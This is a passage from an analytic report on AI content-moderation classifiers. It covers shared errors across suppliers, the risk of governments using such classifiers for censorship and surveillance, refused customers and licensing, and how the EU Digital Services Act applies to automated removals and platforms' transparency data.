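Systems from different suppliers can differ much more. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven of them, including Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and general models such as GPT-4o. Fasching and Lelkes generated more than 1.3 million sentences by combining the names of 125 groups of people with mostly hateful stock phrases. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's service.

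Part of this gap may only reflect different scales, which an operator could correct by setting a different threshold for each system. But no threshold can correct differences that depend on the target. For hateful sentences about Christians, OpenAI's service gave an average score of 0.814 and Perspective gave 0.588. For the same sentences about "woke people", Perspective's average was higher, at 0.508 compared with 0.417 for OpenAI's service. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's summary of the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service marked slurs as harmful even in sentences praising the group, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment.

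The seven systems did not share a policy, and models agree more when they follow the same one. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's rules to Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, the two models reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed even more on the other posts. The researchers also asked the models which rules supported their decisions on the moderated posts. About 40% of the policy's 177 rules never appeared in either model's answers. When the models disagreed, they usually cited different parts of the policy.

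High agreement between models is harmless if they are right, so it matters more how often they err on the same posts. There is little evidence on this for moderation, but in other tasks, models from different companies share many errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Forecasting may exaggerate the problem, because a surprising event makes every well-informed forecaster wrong.

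Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models. If this holds for moderation, platforms that pick the best available model may make similar mistakes even if they buy from different suppliers.

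### The "content cartels" argument

Douek (2020), in *The Rise of Content Cartels*, warned about shared moderation before policy-reading classifiers existed. She defines a content cartel as an arrangement in which platforms work together to remove content or people without adequate oversight. Her main example is a shared database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known images and videos.

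Platforms first shared hashes to find images of child sexual abuse. In 2016, technology executives hesitated to do the same for terrorist material, because it is much less clearly defined and some governments call their opponents terrorists. But European legislators had threatened regulation after attacks in Paris and Brussels, and by the end of the year the companies had announced a shared database. An industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, came to run it.

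Douek makes four objections. A wrong entry can lead to removals on every participating platform, and the person affected can't find out who added it. Announcing a joint effort makes removals look more legitimate than they may be. After the Christchurch massacre in 2019, for example, members reported adding more than 800 hashes, but outsiders couldn't check whether any were of news reports. Large companies also end up setting standards for small ones, which are free to review each match but rarely have the staff. Finally, if ten platforms remove the same video, the public may think each platform judged it separately when they all relied on a single judgement.

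She also describes Perspective as a way for one company's biases to reach other platforms. Taringa!, then the second-largest social platform in Latin America, used Perspective to moderate comments.

A shared classifier is in some ways riskier than a hash database. A wrong hash affects copies of one file and can be deleted by the people who run the database, while a classifier's mistake affects every post with similar features, including future posts, and may require retraining to correct. On the other hand, each platform can choose its own threshold and often its own policy. The word "cartel" also fits less well, because platforms can end up with the same classifier without any agreement, just because it is good and free.

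Douek supports sharing for content that is illegal and fairly clearly defined, such as child sexual abuse images, if there is independent oversight. For legal but disputed speech, she wants each platform to make and justify its own rules. She also proposes that a successful appeal on one platform should correct the shared database for the others. Platforms that use the same classifier could similarly exchange lists of posts it wrongly flagged.

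### What platforms gain by sharing

Small platforms often have no good alternative to shared tools. Douek describes JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site run by one man in Poland, which supporters of the Islamic State used to spread propaganda. He struggled to moderate posts in Arabic, and one option was to remove them all. Joining the shared database gave him a less drastic way to find the propaganda. YouTube, by comparison, had spent more than $100 million on its system for detecting copyright violations.

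Suppose four small platforms could each build their own classifier, but these would wrongly remove 15% of harmless posts, compared with 5% for a shared one. If their errors were independent, all four would remove the same harmless post only about 0.05% of the time, rather than 5%. But there would be three times as many wrongful removals in total, and 48% of harmless posts would be removed from at least one platform. The shared classifier would be better for most users but worse for the few whose posts it misjudges, especially if their dialect or subject makes this happen repeatedly.

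Consistency also has value when the decisions are right. When the messaging service Telegram purged Islamic State accounts, the people running them moved to Riot. After Riot acted against them, they moved to TamTam, a smaller service with less capacity to respond. A shared classifier makes it harder to escape a ban on threats by changing platforms. That is a good reason to remove the same violations everywhere, but it doesn't justify repeating a classifier's mistakes on every platform.

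### Different policies on one model

Supporters of shared models may also reply that platforms can run the same model under different policies. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes Perspective's closure as part of a broader shift to language models that receive the policy as text. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE to work this way.

The reply holds only if a model's verdicts change with the policy. *LPG* (2026) describes a test in which researchers deleted the rule that a text had broken, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised safety model, switched to "safe" in 36% of cases. The general model Qwen3-4B did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned in writing first. The 64% may overstate how well Qwen3-4B adapts to policy changes, because its F1 under the full policy was only 27%, so it may have often missed violations anyway. The comparison with written reasoning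 is fairer, because Qwen3-4B's F1 was then 55%, close to DynaGuard's 57%.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) hypothesizes that safety training shapes a model's verdicts on severe categories so strongly that giving it a different policy barely changes them. If so, four platforms with four different policies could get the same verdict on the posts where their rules differ most.

Other mistakes come from the model misreading a post, whatever the policy says. If a model doesn't recognise "murdering Julius Caesar" as a reference to a play, it may flag the notice under any policy that bans threats. *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, a study from Delft University of Technology, gave models several definitions of hate speech and found errors that persisted under all of them. If a model wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts on each platform, and 3 of those 5 percentage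 points come from misreadings that no policy corrects, at least that same 3% of harmless posts will disappear from all the platforms.

Platforms that choose different classifiers may still rely on the same base model. Of the 11 moderation systems that Chakrabarti and colleagues list, three have versions built on Llama 3.1 8B and two have versions built on versions of Mistral 7B. Suppliers may also get their labels from the same source, for example by using the same large model to label their training data.

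Classifiers built on the same base can still behave differently. CoPE and ShieldGemma share a base but differed widely in how many harmless posts they flagged as hate speech. Bommasani and colleagues found mixed results when they adapted shared base models to different tasks. For images, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on a shared base. For text, failures overlapped most when the researchers left the base unchanged and trained only a small final layer. How a supplier adapts the base, and whose labels it uses, can therefore matter as much as the base.

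Running different policies on one model is thus a good answer to the worry that every platform will enforce the same rules, provided that the model follows those policies. It is a weak answer to the worry about shared misreadings. Those also limit what an operator gains from checking appeals with a second model. If both models wrongly flag a share p of harmless posts and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that the second repeats a mistake of the first is

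p + ρ × (1 − p)

With p at 5%, the chance that a second model also removes a post the first removed wrongly is 5% if the models are independent, 52.5% at a correlation of 0.5, and 84% at the 0.83 calculated from Gomez and colleagues' results. An operator can estimate this chance for its own users by taking posts that moderators have restored, running them through the second model, and calculating what share it would remove.

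## Government use for censorship and surveillance

In November 2022, people in China protested against Covid lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper. Freedom House's *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson, 2023) describes how people used hashtags such as "A4" and "white paper exercise" to get past the censors. A keyword filter that blocks "A4" also blocks adverts for printer paper. A fixed-category classifier would need new labelled examples and retraining to recognise these posts. With a policy-reading classifier, a censor can write "A post breaks this policy if it treats blank paper as a sign of protest, even as a joke" and apply the rule the same day.

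A classifier that can apply a new censorship rule without new training examples helps a state most when it has few censors. Suppose a fixed-category classifier needs 20,000 labelled posts to learn a rule against posts about a protest. At 30 seconds per post, the labelling would take 167 hours. A company with 1,000 reviewers could finish in ten minutes, but a ministry with three would need about seven eight-hour days, and the protest might be over by then.

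It is less clear how much better such a model interprets allusion. *The party's AI* (2025), an Australian Strategic Policy Institute study by Ryan, Allen and colleagues, examined more than 100 Chinese job adverts for content reviewers and concluded that companies still need people to interpret satire, coded speech and shifting political sensitivities. A censor can add a new euphemism to a policy-reading model's instructions in one sentence, but someone has to notice the euphemism first.

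Censors can also tolerate mistakes that would drive users away from an ordinary forum. If a government considers leaving up a call to protest 99 times as bad as wrongly deleting a joke, the calculation a platform would use to set its threshold tells it to delete every post with more than a 1% chance of being such a call. Low precision therefore does little to deter censorship. It matters more in surveillance, because police waste time following up wrong flags.

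### Laws that push platforms to automate

Laws in at least 21 countries require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured political, social or religious speech, according to a Freedom House study by Funk and colleagues that Chakrabarti and colleagues cite to support their warning about misuse. The study's main text gives 22 and includes countries that only set deadlines too short to meet without automation. The figure covers 70 countries between June 2022 and May 2023. It counts laws, so it doesn't show which classifiers the platforms used or what they removed. Chakrabarti and colleagues also cite direct use by a state, Russia, whose communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, openly filters online content with machine learning.

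India's rules, for example, require large platforms to scan automatically for several broad types of content, including anything officials have already ordered them to remove. In early 2023, the government ordered YouTube and Twitter to block a BBC documentary about Narendra Modi's time as chief minister of Gujarat, so the rules required both companies to search for other posts sharing it. In Vietnam, platforms must remove "toxic" content within one day of a notice, and officials have explicitly told companies to use AI for this. Nigeria introduced a 48-hour deadline in 2022, but it is unclear how far the government has enforced it.

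*Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reports that India cut its deadline for platforms to act on content flagged by the authorities from 36 hours to three in February 2026. A platform that has three hours to assess a satirical video will often remove it to be safe. The government doesn't need its own classifier, because the platform pays for one and takes much of the blame for its mistakes.

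Classifiers haven't replaced cruder methods such as internet shutdowns. Funk and colleagues expected automated filters to struggle when a crisis produces a flood of unfamiliar posts. Iran cut off internet access during the protests of 2022, and in 2026 it kept most of its population offline for about 88 days after the United States and Israel attacked the country. A classifier that adapts within hours might make some shutdowns unnecessary. People would then still be able to bank online and message their families, but the government could suppress dissent with less political damage, since people are much less likely to notice a missing post than the loss of their internet connection.

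### China's rules and commercial tools

China has the best-documented system. Its 2025 national standard for generative AI lists 31 risks in five groups. Some, such as terrorism, obscenity and privacy violations, would be familiar to any AI company, but the largest group covers content that violates "core socialist values". Ryan and colleagues report that the test questions accompanying the standard include "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as an example of a violation.

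A developer has to test its model on at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and fewer than 5% of those it should answer. These limits set a minimum recall and a maximum false positive rate, but they still permit a lot of over-refusal. If 1% of users' questions were forbidden, a model that barely met both limits would refuse about five allowed questions for every forbidden one. The actual ratio could be lower, because everyday questions are probably easier than the test questions.

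China's rules for chatbots and platforms overlap by design. The 2024 technical document that preceded the standard defined illegal and harmful information by reference to the country's 2019 rules on online content, which apply to platforms. Since 2022, recommendation algorithms have also had to "adhere to mainstream values". A classifier trained to keep a chatbot within these rules can therefore also detect much of what a company must remove from a social network.

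Chinese companies already sell censorship tools to other businesses. Tencent, WeChat's owner, offers a system that analyses text, images, audio and video for regulatory risks. Baidu's Content Censoring Platform blocks, slows down or queues posts according to a probability threshold, and clients can install it on their own servers. A companion product sends difficult cases to human reviewers and uses their decisions to retrain the models. Ryan and colleagues take these details largely from company descriptions, which are good evidence of what the companies sell but weak evidence of how accurate the tools are.

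Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found a leaked dataset on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. According to China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025), which analysed a small part of the data, each item combines an article with a written instruction for a language model to sort the article into one of 38 categories for "public opinion monitoring". Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) gives the dataset's size as 300 gigabytes, with 133,000 items, but goes further than the evidence by presenting it as part of the effort to make chatbots censor their own answers.

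The three highest-priority categories are military matters, social developments and current affairs. The articles filed under them include the story of a doctor jailed for fraudulent diagnoses, advice for families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained, and an official bulletin about goodwill between Indian and Chinese soldiers. This suggests that the system selects articles by subject, whether or not they criticise the government. The system could help officials decide what to delete, but the dataset doesn't show that anybody deleted a post because of it.

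China Media Project couldn't confirm who built the system or whether its categories came from a company or a regulator. The instruction worked when the researchers pasted it into Baidu's Ernie Bot or DeepSeek with an article. Whoever wrote it was using a general model to classify text according to a written policy, much as OpenAI had proposed for content moderation in 2023.

### Monitoring tools in OpenAI's reports

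OpenAI has published several reports of ChatGPT users who wanted help monitoring social media. The table summarises *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025), *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) and *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). OpenAI banned the users' accounts in all three cases.

| Date | What the users wanted | Models named for the monitoring work | What OpenAI couldn't confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
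| February 2025 | Sales pitches and corrected code for a tool that finds online calls to protest | Mostly Llama 3.1 8B | Whether anyone ran the tool, or sent its findings to Chinese authorities |
| October 2025 | Plans and promotional text for a "probe" that scans six social networks for political, ethnic and religious content | None | Whether a government body used it |
| February 2026 | Edits to reports on covert police operations against critics | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8 | Whether provincial teams used these models as claimed |

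In the first two cases, users wanted help designing, describing or debugging a tool, and OpenAI saw no sign that they ran the monitoring on its models. In the third, the user had links to Chinese law enforcement and described 300 people working on influence operations in one province. OpenAI matched some claims about these operations to real posts, including ones with a rare hashtag, so the user probably did not invent everything. The claims about AI models remain unconfirmed. A further OpenAI (2026) case study from June describes accounts that used the vocabulary of China's public security system and requested help designing monitoring systems.

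These cases show that people working for, or hoping to sell to, the Chinese state want such tools. They don't show how common the tools are, because OpenAI sees only people who use ChatGPT, and it calls its October findings a limited snapshot. OpenAI also has an interest in the subject, since it presents its own products as "democratic AI" in contrast to China's. None of the models in the table is a safety classifier. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 are general language models, and YOLOv8 detects objects in images.

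The 2026 report also describes a way to exploit a platform's moderation without owning any model. According to the user, operators posted abusive replies to the Chinese dissident Hui Bo on X, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of reports about his replies in the hope that X's automated systems would restrict his account. OpenAI couldn't confirm that anybody sent the reports, but X had restricted the account by 29 November 2025. A more accurate classifier might not prevent this, because Hui's replies might have broken the rules if judged without the provocation. Giving the classifier the whole thread and ignoring the number of reports would both help.

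### Pressure on platforms in democracies

Officials in democracies can also influence moderation without passing a law. In August 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives that senior officials in the Biden administration had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove posts about Covid-19, including humour and satire. He added that Meta had made the decisions itself. In October 2025, under the Trump administration, Facebook removed a group that shared sightings of immigration agents in Chicago after the Justice Department contacted the company.

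US law forbids officials to coerce a company into suppressing speech but lets them try to persuade it. The Supreme Court unanimously confirmed the ban on coercion in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). A few weeks later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it dismissed a challenge to the Biden administration's contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that those contacts caused their injuries. The court therefore did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms.

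Platforms also face pressure from officials who think they remove too much content. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer and competition law, opened an inquiry into "tech censorship" in February 2025 and invited complaints from people whose accounts platforms had restricted. That year Meta, X and YouTube agreed to pay a total of about $60 million to settle lawsuits that Donald Trump brought over the suspension of his accounts in 2021. Trump sued as a private citizen, but all three companies settled after he returned to office. In December 2025, the US government barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the bloc's platform law.

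Defenders of the first kind of pressure argue that officials should be able to warn a platform about a false cure or a foreign influence campaign. Defenders of the second argue that a few companies have too much control over political debate. Both concerns are reasonable, but an official who can open an investigation or block a merger has power over a company that an ordinary user with a complaint lacks. The company may agree to a request it considers wrong because refusing could be expensive.

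Policy-reading classifiers make it easier for a platform to give in to either kind of pressure. After a phone call, a platform could add a clause about posts that reveal where immigration agents are, and remove such posts within the hour. It could delete a clause about insults to migrants just as quickly. Neither change requires new labels or a new model, so few people inside the company need to know about it. The platform could also keep the policy and change the confidence threshold for removing posts. In January 2025, two weeks before Trump's inauguration, Meta announced that its automated systems would need much higher confidence before removing a post. This change shows how much a platform can alter its moderation without rewriting a definition, though the timing doesn't prove that political pressure caused it.

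Democracies also monitor critics. Vesteinsson reports that US federal agencies extensively monitored online activists who opposed immigration agents in Minnesota. The account doesn't establish that a language model selected the posts to monitor, so it is evidence that there is demand for monitoring but not that classifiers were used.

### Private messages and chatbot conversations

Anyone can run a classifier on a public post, but usually not on a private message. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, so a classifier on the company's servers receives only unreadable data. To scan such messages, the company has to run the classifier on one of those devices, before encryption or after decryption.

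China has fewer technical obstacles. According to Ryan and colleagues, Tencent's moderation system can check group chats, nicknames and internal announcements on workplace platforms, and assigns risk scores to users whose behaviour looks suspicious. Repeated or severe violations lead to heavier penalties.

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services to detect known child sexual abuse images, new ones and attempts to groom children. Detecting new images and grooming requires classifiers. The European Parliament's position of November 2023 would limit scanning to people or groups under reasonable suspicion, require a court's approval and exclude end-to-end encrypted services. The Council, which represents national governments, agreed in November 2025 to drop mandatory scanning but let companies keep scanning voluntarily. At the end of 2025, Parliament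 and the Council still had to agree on a common text. Voluntary scanning depended on a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules that was due to expire on 3 April 2026, and the Commission had proposed extending it by two years.

Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can order a service to use accredited technology to find child abuse material in private messages. In September 2023, a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could do so only where it was technically feasible and the technology met minimum accuracy standards. Ofcom began consulting on those standards in December 2024.

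Supporters of scanning argue that offenders share images and approach children in private messages, where nobody else is likely to report them. That is true, and a good classifier could find victims whom hash matching misses. One problem is the number of false alarms. Suppose a grooming detector wrongly flags only 0.01% of innocent messages, independently of one another, and somebody sends 20 messages a day. Over a year, the chance of at least one wrong flag is

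1 − 0.9999⁷³⁰⁰ ≈ 52%

Each year, about half of such users would have a private message flagged for possible grooming. In practice, errors would cluster on certain people, such as parents who often message their children, so fewer users would be flagged but some would be flagged many times. Requiring several suspicious messages before anyone looks at an account would reduce false alarms but delay the detection of real grooming.

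Another objection is that the criteria could expand. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos on users' devices against known abuse images, but later abandoned it. The company said in a 2023 letter that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance. Classifiers that apply a written policy strengthen this objection. A list of image hashes can only find copies of particular images, and outsiders can at least demand controls on who adds to it. If a phone used such a classifier to judge messages, a government could order the company to add a clause about protests to the policy without changing anything else on the device. Supporters reply that the law can restrict scanning to child abuse, but this protects people only as long as the courts enforce the restriction and parliament doesn't amend it.

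Chatbot conversations have less technical protection because the company has to read a prompt to answer it. Under China's standard, providers are to set rules for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal or harmful prompts. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that human reviewers check conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others, and may refer imminent threats to the police. Its reports on Chinese accounts also depended on reading those users' prompts. People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and political doubts that they might not post publicly, so a change in the classifier's criteria could expose more about them than it would on a social network.

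### Licences, vetting and refused customers

Chakrabarti and colleagues recommend a version of the OpenRAIL licence that would forbid mass surveillance, with definitions drawn from guidance by a UN special rapporteur. Anyone who passed the model on would have to pass on the restrictions too. The researchers expect the licence to increase accountability "in places where rule of law is respected". A French company might therefore decline to sell a monitoring tool because it feared a lawsuit, but a police contractor in a country without independent courts would have little reason to worry about one.

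Meta released Llama 3.1 with an acceptable use policy, but the model's name still appeared in the code for a tool that supposedly reported protests to Chinese authorities. Meta may not have known about the tool, because people can run the model on their own computers. This one case doesn't show how many other users the policy deterred.

The Apache 2.0 licence of gpt-oss-safeguard contains no restrictions on use. In a separate usage policy, OpenAI mainly asks users to comply with applicable law, which in some countries requires censorship. The advantage of Apache 2.0 is that a small forum can use the model without asking a lawyer whether its moderation counts as surveillance. Under a licence that prohibits surveillance, this can be unclear, because a forum that scores every post is technically doing what a surveillance system does, and the licence has to distinguish the two by purpose.

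Under vetted access, the supplier checks applicants before giving them the classifier. OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images, announced in November 2026 and offered only to vetted organisations, shows that this can work for a narrow task with a limited number of applicants. For a general classifier that applies each customer's written policy, the supplier would have to ask who applicants are and what rules they intend to enforce, and an approved customer could change its policy the next day. To keep checking, the supplier would need to see the policies or the posts, which a support group might not want to share. A supplier that decides who may use the classifier is also an obvious target for pressure from its own government.

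A company that hosts its models can refuse customers and close accounts. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China, and, according to Axios, its policies prohibit using AI for communications surveillance or for monitoring people without authorisation. But in another OpenAI case study, Chinese users who probably worked for a contractor serving provincial governments accessed the models through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location.

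A refusal may also have little effect on the final result. In October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. Later that month, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked for help with the wording. The operators had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. However, because OpenAI hosted the model, it saw the request and could warn others about the campaign, which it could not have done with an open release.

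### How much an open release adds

For China, there is a strong case that openly releasing a classifier such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard adds little to what censors can already do. Tencent and Baidu sell complete systems, Chinese companies release capable models of their own, and the instruction in the leaked dataset worked on ordinary chatbots. Meta made a similar point in response to the report about Llama. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT "Seem to Originate from China"*, the company didn't confirm that the tool used its model, and it pointed out that many others were available.

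Most governments have less capacity for censorship than China's, so a free safety classifier may help them more. Funk and colleagues found that automated removal was becoming popular with governments that have less technical and regulatory capacity, such as Nigeria's. A ministry with three reviewers gains more from a free model than Tencent does. But that ministry could also download a general model such as Qwen or Gemma, so releasing a safety classifier helps it only to the extent that the classifier is more useful for censorship than the general model.

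Chakrabarti and colleagues' hate speech test gives an idea of this difference. Llama 3.1 8B, the model named most often in the monitoring tool's code, had a precision of 59% and a recall of 96%. CoPE, which is about the same size, had 89% and 93%. For every 1,000 correct flags, Llama would produce about 695 wrong ones and CoPE about 124. An agency whose officers read every flagged post would save a lot of time with CoPE, though it would miss slightly more of the posts it wanted.

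These figures probably overstate what a censor would gain. CoPE's developers tested it only in English and trained it on harms such as threats and drug sales, not on criticism of officials. The gap also shrinks as general models improve, and some already judge posts better than specialised classifiers do. Specialised models still cost less, which matters most to a government that wants to check every message its citizens send.

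Language may be a larger obstacle for censors than policy. Ryan and colleagues report that the Chinese state is funding models to monitor content in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because commercial models handle some of these languages poorly and companies have little reason to improve their performance. An open classifier that worked well in Uyghur could add more to surveillance than another good English one. It could also help Uyghur speakers abroad moderate their own forums, where existing tools work poorly.

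If ten suppliers each publish a slightly cheaper and more accurate model, each can truthfully say that its own release changed almost nothing, although together they have made censorship much cheaper. This is a good reason for suppliers to judge their releases jointly, but withholding them would work only if all ten agreed, including the Chinese ones. A supplier can still decide which abilities to develop and publish. Better recognition of threats or scams helps most forums, whereas a ready-made policy for finding calls to protest would mainly help people who want to stop protests.

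## Legal duties of operators and suppliers

Suppose the drama club's notice, "Come and watch us murder Julius Caesar on Friday", appears on a large social network in the EU. A classifier marks it as a threat, and the network removes it without anyone reading it. EU law gives the club a right to an explanation and an appeal, and requires the network to report how often its automated tools make mistakes. All these duties fall on the network, as the operator. The classifier's supplier usually owes the club nothing, even though its training labels may have caused the model to treat "murder" as a threat.

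### One post under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to almost all online services in the EU since February 2024. The article numbers here follow the final text from the Council of the EU.

Article 14(1) requires the network's terms to describe its moderation policies, procedures and tools, including algorithmic decision-making and human review, so the club can find out that the network uses software to assess posts. But the article doesn't expressly require the network to name the model or publish the exact policy text the model receives. If the model received a shortened policy that omitted the published exception for fiction, the club could invoke Article 14(4), which requires operators to apply their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to freedom of expression.

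Article 17 requires the network to send the club a statement of reasons by the day it removes the notice. The statement must cover:

- what the network did and, where relevant, where and for how long
- the facts it relied on, including whether somebody had reported the post
- whether automated tools found the post or helped to decide on it
- which law or clause of the terms the post breaks, and why
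- how the club can challenge the decision

A fixed-category classifier might return only "violence, 0.83", which doesn't explain why the notice breaks a particular clause. A policy-reading classifier can name the clause and write a sentence about it, but that sentence may not describe how the model reached its verdict. Article 17(4) requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that the law sets no benchmark for this, so platforms largely decide how much detail to give.

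The club then has at least six months to complain to the network, free of charge (Article 20). The first removal can be fully automatic, but under Article 20(6) qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the network can't rely solely on automation to make them. The article doesn't specify how much a person must do. The network clearly satisfies the rule if one of these staff reads the notice and sees that it advertises a play. A supervisor who approves 400 machine-written decisions an hour spends nine seconds on each, and a court might not accept that as supervision.

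Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This isn't an error rate for classifiers, because the figure includes decisions made by people and users are more likely to appeal when they think the platform was wrong. But many people who lose a harmless post never complain.

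An appeal form also has to let the club explain itself. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users challenge decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to the law firm Slaughter and May, one problem was that users had trouble adding explanations or evidence to an appeal (*Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). Meta denied any breach but later offered changes, which the Commission made binding on 30 November 2026. Meta has four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

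If the network rejects the complaint, the club can take it to any certified out-of-court settlement body (Article 21). This costs the club little or nothing, and the network pays the fees if it loses. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases, so the play will be over by then. Its decision doesn't bind the network, but the club can still go to court. In the first half of 2025, such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, a tiny number compared with the tens of millions of internal appeals. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases.

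Small companies have fewer duties. A firm with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million is exempt from the rules on complaints, settlement bodies and transparency reports, unless its platform has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A town forum run by such a firm must still describe its moderation and give reasons for a removal. But it needn't offer an appeal, even though it may be less able than a large network to notice a classifier's mistakes.

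Other recent EU legislation has mostly not changed this procedure. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a package of amendments to data-protection law, cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that the KIDS Act, a September 2026 proposal on protecting children online, is a separate regulation. In May 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) circulated a correction to the DSA's Italian text. A larger revision could follow the evaluation that the Commission opened on 4 December 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, the evaluation covers complaint-handling and out-of-court settlement, among other subjects, and the Commission aims to finish it by November 2027.

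The DSA gives operators reasons both to remove posts and to leave them up. A platform can become liable for illegal content if it knows about it and doesn't act quickly, and under Article 16(3) a sufficiently clear report from a user counts as knowledge. That encourages a platform to remove a reported post when in doubt. But every removal also creates work, since the platform has to send reasons, handle a possible complaint and perhaps pay a dispute settlement body. Small platforms are exempt from most of this work, so they have the least reason to leave a doubtful post up.

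### What the official data show

Platforms covered by the full rules send their statements of reasons to the Commission's public DSA Transparency Database (Article 24(5)). Their public reports must also include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools (Article 15(1)(e)). The largest platforms must break accuracy down by official EU language (Article 42(2)(c)). The reports covering the second half of 2025 were the first to use a common template. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) notes that the reports and the database now use matching categories, so people can check one against the other.

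Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, did this for eight social networks, which had sent the database 630 million statements in those six months. TikTok marked about 91% of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their statements in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as manual, which the researchers consider implausible because most of the posts had been online for less than a day. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that the field for whether a decision was automated is filled in on every published statement, but the entries are not reliable.

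The number of decisions in the database doesn't match the platforms' own reports either. If adverts are left out, YouTube reported 30 million removals and other actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, but the database has about 170,000. X reported 21 million and sent none to the database. For actions that followed a user's report of illegal content, Snapchat has 1,755,538 in the database and 2,961 in its own report. Platforms must be classifying the same decisions differently in the database and in their reports, or leaving some out.

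The Commission reported that 99% of platforms' decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms. Some of the content involved may also have been illegal, as Trujillo and colleagues found that several platforms record illegal content as a breach of their terms. Snapchat, the only one to mark the overlap systematically, reported that 29% of its decisions under its terms also involved illegal content.

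The table shows the accuracy, precision and recall that platforms reported for their automated moderation. The last column is a calculation from those figures. If all three describe the same set of posts, the share of violations in that set must be

share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
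|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 63–86% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 95–98% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, without adverts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

These platforms evidently didn't test their tools on comparable posts. TikTok's figures are consistent with a sample in which nearly every post broke the rules, so a tool that flagged everything would have had about the same precision. The precision of TikTok's tool on ordinary traffic could be much lower. Facebook's figures are consistent with a sample closer to ordinary traffic. Its tools' accuracy rounds to 100% because violations are rare, even though the tools missed nearly half of them.

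Snapchat's figures for accuracy, precision and recall can't describe the same posts, because that precision and recall would imply an accuracy of at least 89%. Snapchat may have averaged results from different tools or countries. YouTube's recall would mean that its tools found about one in every 670 violations. YouTube probably used an unusual definition of recall, such as counting only posts removed without human involvement.

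Only Facebook and Instagram gave results for all 24 official languages. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Nobody outside the companies can recalculate the figures from the database, because it doesn't contain the posts.

The data are good evidence that large platforms rely heavily on automation and that many appeals succeed, but poor evidence of which platform's classifiers make fewer mistakes. They also don't identify which supplier's model made a decision. Enforcement hasn't focused on these problems so far. In its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA, in December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million over its verification marks, advertising records and access for researchers (Peers, 2026).

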